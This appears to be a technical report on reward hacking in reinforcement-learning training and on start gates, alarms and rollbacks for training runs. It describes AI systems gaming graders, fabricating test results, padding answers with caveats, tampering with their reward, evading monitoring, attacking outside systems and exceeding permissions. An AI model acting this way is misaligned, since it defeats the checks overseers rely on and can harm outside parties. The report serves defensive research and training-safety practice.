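In five of the nine cases, larger models earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of these, true reward fell suddenly at a certain model size, as the policy's behaviour changed. In one traffic task, for example, the policy controlled a car joining a motorway, and the proxy reward was the average speed of all vehicles. Small policies merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. The average speed rose because the many motorway cars no longer had to brake, but the average journey took longer because the stopped car never arrived. A team that tested only small policies would not have seen this behaviour.

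Pan and colleagues varied capability by changing the number of weights, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. As a cross-check, they also varied the number of training steps, the precision of the policy's actions and the quality of its observations. More precise driving left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. Giving the pandemic policy better information through more virus testing tended to lower the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, longer training on the reward that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger models had shown no such problem. The count of five in nine therefore depends on which kind of capability a team varies.

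Over 30 episodes per policy, the proxy and true rewards usually had a strong positive correlation, and only the motorway-speed reward had a negative one. The correlation was higher early in training than late, so a designer who checked it on an early policy would have approved most of these proxies. These proxies would probably also have beaten the random-reward controls that Shao and colleagues recommend.

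The policies were small networks in simulators, and the researchers chose the faults themselves, so five in nine is not an estimate for real projects. At least one of the true rewards is also debatable. In the insulin task, larger models reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which is a failure only for a patient who would choose the cheapest treatment over the safest.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Each of the three detectors in their main comparison scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

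### Whether stronger models hack more

Later studies differ on the effect of capability. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold like Pan's in its test environment, where visible hacking appeared only in models large enough to predict what the grader would accept. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward.

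*SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long projects, found the opposite trend. Both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on hidden tests. The gap shrank as general ability rose but never reached zero. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models also hacked less, but a model with 32 billion weights still had a hacking rate of 11.9% with the better reward and clean data.

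Finished models differ in training as well as capability, so comparing their exploit rates does not isolate the effect of capability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared the language model DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version of it trained further by reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, gives their exploit rates as 0.6% and 13.9% respectively, but draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from such figures. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports newer results from the testing company Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. All three are recent models from leading developers, so a lack of capability is unlikely to explain the low rates.

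Task difficulty may explain part of the conflict between these findings. A capable model can often do a task honestly, in which case an exploit gains it nothing. In GRPO, an exploit gets no advantage if every other answer in its group is correct, but a large one if all the others fail. Training therefore rewards exploits most on tasks that are too hard for the policy, and developers keep adding harder tasks as their models improve. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model hacked less often than any of its predecessors on coding problems with no honest solution. Its rate was still 37.5%, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged hacking.

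A low exploit rate in a finished model also gives limited reassurance about the next training run. The rate is measured when exploits are not being reinforced, whereas training on a faulty reward reinforces them thousands of times.

### Why a small average error guarantees little

A team might hope to rule out such flaws by scoring many outputs, comparing the scores with careful human judgments and finding a small average error. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved how little this guarantees. In their setting, a base model writes the outputs, and both the true reward and the computed one lie between 0 and a maximum, R_max. The quality of the computed reward is its mean squared error on the base model's own outputs:

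ε² = average of (computed reward − true reward)²

Regret is the amount of true reward lost compared with a good reference policy. For best-of-N selection with enough samples, regret is at most a constant times

R_max × C × log(R_max/ε) / N + √(N ε²)

C measures coverage as the reference policy's probability of writing an output divided by the base model's, averaged over the reference policy's outputs. As N grows, the first part of the bound shrinks because the samples are more likely to include a good answer, but the second part grows because they are also more likely to include an answer that the reward overrates. Huang and colleagues also proved that for any N there are cases where the regret is about as large as the second part, ignoring logarithmic factors.

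In the opening example, the error is 1 on one output in 10,000 and 0 on the rest, so ε² is 0.0001. A test on 1,000 random outputs would find no error 90% of the time. But √(N ε²) is 0.1 at N = 100 and reaches 1, the entire range of the reward, at N = 10,000.

Using the scores more cautiously helps only up to a point. For any selection method, there are cases with a regret of at least

¼ √(C ε²)

provided C is 16 or more. If the reference policy writes only outputs that the base model produces once in 10,000 attempts, C is 10,000 and the unavoidable loss in such a case is 0.25. Huang and colleagues designed a method that distrusts high scores on outputs the base model rarely writes. It matches this limit up to a constant, and its guarantee does not get worse as N grows.

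These worst-case results prove that such rewards exist, but they don't show how often real graders resemble them. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound that depends on the reward's largest error rather than its average error. A team that could cap the largest error would be safe, but random tests are a poor way to measure it.

Real reward models do make large errors that a reasonable average can hide. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit a particular weakness. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. But one model did so only 21% of the time, well below chance, on a weakness the paper calls hedge stripping. The largest model, with 20 billion weights, did worse than several smaller ones on most weaknesses.

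### When more tests help

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a related bound for policies trained with a KL penalty. In the notation of the running example, it is

regret ≤ M × V / (2β)

V is the variance of the reward's error on the tested outputs. M is the largest factor by which training makes any output more likely than it was among the tests, whether the policy trains on the computed reward, the true reward or a blend of the two. The bound assumes training reaches the best policy, and the regret it limits includes the KL penalty.

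Suppose β is 0.05 and the tests give V = 0.0001. If M is 2, the regret is at most 0.002. If M is 10,000, the bound is 10, which guarantees nothing for a reward between 0 and 1. Testing more outputs of the same kind makes the estimate of V more precise but doesn't change M. To lower M, the team has to test outputs like those the trained policy will write.

Poor coverage can also make testing inadequate, however much of it a team does. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) proves that, for rewards built from a set of features, no way of labelling the pool of test outputs can make up for the absence of a feature that the best policy relies on. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, poor coverage magnifies the average error whatever method the team uses to learn the reward.

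Reading the highest-scoring outputs instead of a random sample is an easy improvement. In the opening example, a team could have the grader score 30,000 outputs and read the top 20. This gives a 95% chance of seeing a worthless output, compared with 0.2% for 20 random ones. It still fails if the model writing the outputs would produce the exploit only once in a billion attempts. The team then needs a stronger model, or one made to look for exploits.

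### Reward hacking in production training

Developers have found such flaws in their main models' training. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers faults in the company's training environments. According to Xataka's Spanish account of the post, *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), Mythos Preview began to write comments to a "reviewer" during reinforcement learning in February 2026, in tasks that were not supposed to have one. It also learned to add too many caveats, because they increased a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version of the model saved three days earlier and changed the environment before continuing.

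By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and reviewed them. More than 10% had a problem of some kind, though the share with an exploitable reward may be lower. Some human reviewers had also dismissed real alerts as false alarms.

*Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI agents, describes a smaller case with a clearer mechanism. In its reinforcement-learning experiments, the policy learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which caused the language model judging them to accept wrong answers.

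Known-answer tests could have caught several of these flaws, if the list of answers had included the right ones:

| Flaw | A test that would probably have found it |
|---|---|
| Caveats raise an honesty score | Score one answer with and without ten needless caveats |
| Irrelevant code confuses the judge | Add code to an answer known to be wrong |
| A task is broken | Score the reference solution and an empty answer |

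The comments to a reviewer are harder to classify, because Xataka did not report whether they raised the reward. Adding such a comment to a wrong answer and scoring it again would show whether they do. All these tests take minutes to write once someone has thought of the exploit. The last one needs no imagination, so a team can run it on every task from the start. The first two concern outputs that an ordinary model rarely writes, so a team might not think of them until a policy has produced some.

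An undetected exploit can cause harm beyond its own task. Qi, Wright and colleagues, in *training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Anthropic model on 80 production environments they knew were exploitable. In later simulations, the model attacked outside computer systems to obtain answers, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. The version saved before this training never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model behaved well in tests that had no obvious grader, so ordinary safety tests would have been unlikely to reveal the problem.

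The researchers selected environments for their flaws, so the experiment overstates the effect of an ordinary run with a few bad environments. They think it plausibly represents a run whose developers made no serious effort to prevent hacking. They also expect hacking to become harder to remove as models improve, as does Anthropic in its later assessment of the security incidents.

### Using models to search for flaws

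If capable models find flaws that people miss, developers can have those models search for flaws before training starts. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 benchmark tasks without showing them the graders' code. The models found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, 47 of 89 tasks were exploitable.

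Zeng and colleagues then automated the repairs. Their system first moves the grader to a separate environment that the policy cannot modify. One copy of a model, which can read the grader's code, tries to earn full marks without doing the task. Another copy repairs whatever the first one exploited. The system accepts a repair only if it passes review, known honest solutions still pass, and a fresh attempt at the task succeeds. It then attacks the repaired grader again, for up to 15 rounds.

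The model doing this work was GPT-5.6-Luna, and the researchers tested the results against stronger models. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 102 Terminal Bench tasks:

| Grader | Attack, task description only | Attack, with published exploits | Attack, with the grader's code | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Moved to a separate environment | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
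| After all repairs | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

A weaker model can therefore remove many flaws that a stronger one would exploit, with little effect on honest solutions. The attacker's access to the code was essential. When the attacker lacked it, 91.2% of Opus 5's attacks still succeeded against the final grader if Opus 5 could read the code. Without the checks on repairs, Opus 5's honest success rate fell to 71.2%.

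The remaining 63.1% is a serious limit. A policy in training normally cannot read the grader's code, so it is easier to defend against, but it gets far more attempts and learns from the score of each one. Across three benchmarks, Opus 5 could originally exploit 295 tasks from the description alone. After the repairs, 201 of these withstood three further attempts, which is few compared with the number made in training. An exploit that works 5% of the time has an 86% chance of failing in all three attempts, but a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in a single group of 16 answers.

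### Repairing the grader between stages

A team can also repair the grader as training exposes its flaws. In *Gaia2*, adding a check on the style of the answers stopped the exploit in follow-up experiments. But repairing the grader does not undo the weight updates that the exploit has already caused, so a team may also have to return to an earlier version of the model, as Anthropic did.

One round of repairs is rarely enough. In a software task that Zeng and colleagues describe, each fix led the attacker to a different weakness, from replaced tests to fabricated results. After repeated rounds, Opus 5 failed all three attempts to exploit the task, even with access to the grader's code, but it succeeded in all three against a version repaired only once. Across the 102 tasks, 83.3% of such attacks still succeeded after a single round of repairs with the same kinds of checks, compared with 63.1%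 after repeated rounds. Progress also slowed, with the attack success rate falling from 76.8% after two rounds to 67.0% after ten.

Repairs between stages depend on someone noticing the exploit, and Pan's smaller motorway policies showed no sign of it. If a team repairs only the flaws its current policy has revealed, those that only the next policy can find will remain when the next stage starts. Searching with a model at least as capable as the next policy should leave fewer of these flaws. Zeng and colleagues suggest continuing the search during training so that repairs keep pace with the policy, but they have not yet tested their method in a reinforcement-learning run.

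## Deciding whether a run may start and when to stop it

By the time a large run is ready, a team has test logs, review comments and curves from small runs, some of which describe code that has since changed. To decide from these results whether the run may start, the team uses a start gate, which lists the required results, sets a pass condition for each and names the people who can stop the run from starting. The team should write the conditions before it sees the results, because people are tempted to call a fault minor just before a launch.

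### A one-page gate

Suppose the team in the running example has lowered the length coefficient to 0.0004 and kept the 2,000-token limit. The reward is now

R = c − 0.0004 L − 0.05 k

and the hand-calculated scores of answers A to D become 0.82, 0.56, −0.14 and −0.34. The gate might look like this:

| Required result | Pass condition | Signatory | Changes that void the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Every listed pair ranks in the intended order, including the hard question | Owner of the objective | A coefficient, the token limit or a new type of question |
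| Reward tests | All tests pass, and the value entering the advantage calculation for answer A is 0.82 | Someone who did not write the reward code | Any code between the answer's text and the optimiser |
| Grader tests | No listed wrong answer passes, at most 5% of right answers fail, and no string planted in the reasoning reaches the grader | Someone outside the group that wrote the grader | The grader's code, instructions or model; the data |
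| Exploit search | A model at least as capable as the expected final policy finds no exploit in 1,000 attempts | Leader of the search | A stronger starting model, or any change to the grader |
| Small runs | Real values of c beat shuffled ones on all five seeds, and no reader objects to the sampled episodes | Run leader | Starting weights, algorithm or learning rate |
| Distributed step | Gradients match a one-GPU reference on answers of very different lengths | Systems engineer | Number of GPUs, the way they split the work, compiler or library version |
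| Stop drill | The person on call halts a trial run and resumes it from a saved copy | Person on call | The launch software or the alarms |

The run starts only when every row has a signature next to its evidence. A pass can still be weak evidence. For example, if 1,000 attempts at an exploit all fail, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3 in 1,000, and a long run contains far more than 1,000 attempts.

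The gate also needs a rule for overruling a failed check. After its reviewers wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings, Anthropic began tightening the criteria for dismissing them. In the running example, the rule could require a signatory who wants to overrule a check to supply a worked case in which the check gives the wrong result.

### Changes that void an earlier pass

A change is material if it could alter a result that someone has signed for. Programmers are poor judges of this, as the refactor that reversed OpenAI's reward in 2019 shows, so an automatic check is safer. For each row, the launch script can store a fingerprint of the relevant code, settings, data and library versions, and block the run if any of them has changed. This cancels some passes unnecessarily, such as when a programmer corrects a comment, but repeating the unit tests takes seconds.

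Repeating the small runs takes much longer, so a team could keep the results it already has if the new code matches the old on one fixed batch, as in the refactor check described earlier. A person should still sign off on that exception, since one batch may not test the part that changed. Resuming a paused run counts as a start, because people often change code during a pause.

Anthropic applied a rule like this after it froze changes to its production environments in April 2026. Rewards and environments must now meet an agreed specification, and every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could enter another run.

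New knowledge can invalidate an earlier pass even if the code hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines from September 2026, addresses this. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article on the guidelines, that discovering a problem that may undermine the argument for a run's safety should trigger a plan to pause every run that relies on that argument.

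### How much checking a run deserves

Let q be the chance that a fault remains, d the chance that a further check would catch it, and S the cost of missing it. The check is worth doing if it costs less than

q × d × S

With q = 10% and d = 60%, a team should be willing to spend up to 6% of S on a check. If a fault would waste the whole run, that is 60 GPU-hours for a run of 1,000 GPU-hours and 60,000 for a run of a million. S can also exceed the value of the compute the run uses, because a faulty model may harm people after its release. A check that serves many runs is worth more. Redwood Research guessed that building a process for vetting environments would take a couple of weeks, which seem well worth spending for this reason.

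More of the same check soon stops paying, however. Suppose a fault shows in a share p of episodes and S is measured in episode readings, so that reading one episode costs 1. The expected cost of reading n random episodes is n + qS(1 − p)^n. For small p, this is lowest at about

n = ln(qSp) / p

With q = 0.1 and p = 0.01, the best number of episodes to read is about 230 when S is 10,000, 460 when S is 100,000 and 690 when S is a million. Raising the stakes a hundredfold therefore justifies only three times as much reading, so the rest of a larger budget should go to other kinds of check.

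### How misses combine

If three checks each miss 40% of faults and their misses are independent, 6.4% of faults (0.4³) get past all three. If all three are based on the same misreading of the formula, they miss the same faults, so 40% still get past.

Most cases lie in between. Suppose a share s of all faults comes from a shared misreading that hides them from every check, while the checks miss the other faults independently. If each check still misses 40% overall, three of them together miss

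s + (1 − s) × ((0.4 − s) / (1 − s))³

| Faults from a shared misreading | Missed by three checks | Missed by six checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |

Even with a 10% share, doubling the number of checks barely helps. The reward tests for the running example had such a gap, since none of them caught that L was measured in characters. Another test that calls the reward function with a ready-made L would miss this too.

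A team can measure how often its checks miss the same faults by planting faults and recording which checks catch each one. Suppose two checks each miss 20 of 50 planted faults. If their misses were independent, they would have about 8 in common. If they have 16 in common, the second check catches only 4 of the 20 faults the first one missed. Someone outside the team should plant the faults, because people who share a misreading won't think to plant the faults it keeps them from seeing.

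Checks become less alike when their expected results come from different sources. One reviewer can compare the code with the formula, while another ranks finished answers by hand without seeing the code or the formula. A third can read the exact text and numbers that reach the grader and the optimiser in a trial run. Varying the test conditions also helps, such as testing long answers on several GPUs if the other checks used short answers on one.

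Under OpenAI's guidelines, once a team has written its case for a run, a member of another team looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk independently and writes a report, to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to the research leader or vice-president responsible, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

If three reviewers can each veto a run, and each would refuse a faulty one 60% of the time, at least one of them refuses it 94% of the time, provided they judge independently. But they all read the same documents, so one wrong measurement could mislead all three. More vetoes also block more sound runs. If each reviewer refuses 10% of sound runs, again independently, 27% of sound runs are refused by at least one reviewer. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would like the board and members of the technical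 staff to have vetoes too, so that they aren't concentrated at one level of management. Technical staff might also have seen evidence that was left out of the summary.

### Learning rules from healthy runs

Some faults will pass any gate. After its models broke into outside computer systems during tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately broken hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Those audits examined finished models, but a start gate has the same weakness because it tests for the faults its designers expected.

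TrainCheck, a 2025 tool, looks for faults during a run. As Gwardys describes it, the tool records library calls and variable values in training programs known to work, infers invariants from those records, and checks whether a new run obeys them. In the running example, it might find that every healthy run computes new gradients before each weight update, and that full copies of the model on different GPUs are identical after the update. If one GPU skips an update, its copy differs at once, long before the loss curve looks odd.

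TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training iteration. Most of these errors were in distributed training, compilers and frameworks. The errors were already known, so the result doesn't give a detection rate for unknown ones.

The method learns its rules from a healthy run, which a new pipeline doesn't have. Other projects may supply rules about a common library, but not about a new reward function. Learning from a faulty run is worse than having no example, because the tool then treats the fault as normal. A tool that learned from Hugging Face's trial runs of SmolLM3 would have accepted their matching random seeds, which were a bug. Similarly, if every trial run measured L in characters, the main run could do the same without breaking any learned rule.

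Learned rules can also hold by coincidence. If a tool learns 1,000 rules and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false violation at any step, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms over 100,000 steps, enough to make people ignore it. Recording every call also slows training. If recording makes a step take ten times as long, using it on 100 steps out of 100,000 adds only 0.9% to the running time. The best steps to record are the first few and those after every restart or software change.

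People can write the first invariants for a new pipeline by hand from the specification, without needing an earlier run. For example, a separate program could take ten random episodes at each checkpoint, count the tokens, fetch the grader's verdict and recompute R for each one. If the result differs from the reward that training used, the code no longer matches the specification.

### Alarms and the authority to halt

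Each alarm needs a threshold and a response, written down before the run. For the running example they might be:

| Signal | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The recomputed R differs from the one that training used | Halt |
| Correctness | It falls by more than 6 points on 500 new questions while R rises | Halt |
| Average k | It is still 0 after several updates, or clearly below 0 | Halt |
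| Average k | It doubles within 100 steps | Read episodes |
| Length | The share of answers at the 2,000-token limit doubles | Read episodes |
| Sampled text | A reader finds a high-scoring answer that nobody on the team would have rewarded | Pause and investigate |

Since a KL divergence is never negative, an average k below 0 needs an explanation. A small negative value can be sampling noise, but a large one suggests that the code has swapped the two models or is using log-probabilities from programs that compute them differently.

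Someone who reads samples during a run may take a while to find a growing exploit. Suppose an exploit starts in 0.01% of answers, its share doubles every 50 steps, and someone reads 20 random answers every 100 steps. They have a 50% chance of seeing it by step 400 and a 94% chance by step 500, when about a tenth of answers contain it. Reading the highest-scoring answers as well should reveal it sooner.

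An alarm helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's 2019 run continued to its end while the team slept. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automatic investigators that use more compute. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The September guidelines add an automatic pause if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

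OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. The system looks for actions such as data theft and unauthorised access, not errors in the objective. Monitoring for those errors takes much less computing power because it can be done by recomputing a few rewards. Stopping by default suits both kinds of monitoring. On the 384 GPUs that trained SmolLM3, a fault that goes unnoticed for an eight-hour night wastes 3,072 GPU-hours. A false alarm that idles the machines for half an hour wastes 192, so stopping by default saves GPU time overall if there are fewer than 16 false alarms for each lost night it prevents.

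Alarms must not affect the reward. If a detector ends an episode and the policy scores 0 as a result, training teaches the policy to avoid triggering the detector, possibly by hiding the behaviour it is meant to catch. Anthropic modified the detector in its training environments to avoid giving the model this incentive.

Stopping a run also has to work in practice. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports on an essay by David Robinson, who had led safety transparency at OpenAI. He cited an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. The stop drill in the gate is meant to expose such a failure while the stakes are low.

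### Rollback, repair or restart

After a halt, the team can repair the code and continue with the current weights, roll back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the damage, or start again. The choice depends on whether and when the fault affected the weights. If it corrupted only a log, the team can just repair the log. If it affected the weights from the first step, every checkpoint is damaged, which is why Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens.

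Anthropic's three-day rollback of Claude Mythos Preview shows why fixing faulty training environments may not be enough. The model had a habit of writing to a reviewer who wasn't there, which Anthropic believes spread from environments whose instructions mentioned a reviewer. Changing those environments and continuing the run would have left the habit in the weights.

Rolling a run back a few days often loses less time than continuing in the hope that more training will remove a bad habit. Suppose a team discovers on day 30 of a 60-day run that the policy has been learning an exploit since day 27. Rolling back to day 27 loses 3 days. If the team instead repairs the grader and continues, then finds on day 60 that the habit has survived, it has to return to day 27 and loses 33 days. Continuing loses less time on average only if the chance that the habit survives is below 3/33, or about 9%.

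A team can resume only from a checkpoint it has saved, so it should keep checkpoints for longer than a fault is likely to stay hidden. In the example of the growing exploit, that means keeping them for at least 500 steps, along with a few much older ones in case the estimate is wrong. Each checkpoint needs to include the optimiser's stored values, the position in the data and the state of the random number generators, or the resumed run will differ from the original. The team should also test the old checkpoint for the fault, because the damage may have started before anyone could see it.

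The later an error is found, the more training a rollback discards. Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training. OpenAI found after training that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its permissions. It cancelled the release, but hopes to run new reinforcement learning on the same base model, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. This would roll back all of the reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not describe the cause as a coding error, but a team that finds a coding error that late has the same options.

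### What developers did and what they promised in 2026

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's September guidelines apply the idea earlier, at the training stage. OpenAI believes structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", but treats a full safety case as an aspiration. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They include automatic and manual reviews of training data and bar automated graders from seeing the model's reasoning.

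These measures overlap with the gate for the running example but do not replace it, because a well-contained run can be safe and still train a useless model if L is in the wrong unit.

The companies' statements mix finished actions with plans. The table separates them as of the end of November 2026:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Three-day rollback (Anthropic) | Done in February |
| New certificates for repaired environments (Anthropic) | Done after the freeze in April |
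| Pause of higher-risk training environments (Anthropic) | Lasted several weeks in the summer; some were still paused on 31 August |
| Two-week pause of reinforcement learning on models intended for release (OpenAI) | Done by 18 August |
| Dissent reports, vetoes and automatic pauses (OpenAI) | Guidelines that OpenAI was putting into effect in September |
| Safety cases for training (OpenAI) | An aspiration in September; in use by November, according to OpenAI |
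| Outside assessors (OpenAI) | Agreements signed on 16 November |
| Proof of safeguards before each new level of capability (OpenAI) | Proposed to the industry on 30 November |

Even for the completed actions, the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts. These accounts show that large developers can stop and reverse training, but not how many faults their gates catch. The two companies also disagreed about when to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic argued its most capable models did not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report.

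Alongside its August pause, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while smaller runs tested the model's behaviour and the safeguards. This resembles a staged run. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a required safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Those reviews control where a model can be used, whereas the gate in the running example controls whether training starts.

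The outside assessors could provide better evidence. OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and intends their work to complement its safety cases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will place six people in the company for four months. One claim they will test is that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that their access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

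Competition makes stopping a run harder. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cites the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision Anthropic says was unrelated to any safety incident.

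OpenAI's proposed standards would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so coding errors that distort the loss also distort perplexity. For example, a loss of 2 gives a perplexity of 7.4, but code that divides by half the correct number of tokens would report a loss of 4 and a perplexity of 55. The model would look much weaker than it is and could pass a threshold unnoticed. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's published values come from its own internal code, which outsiders cannot check.
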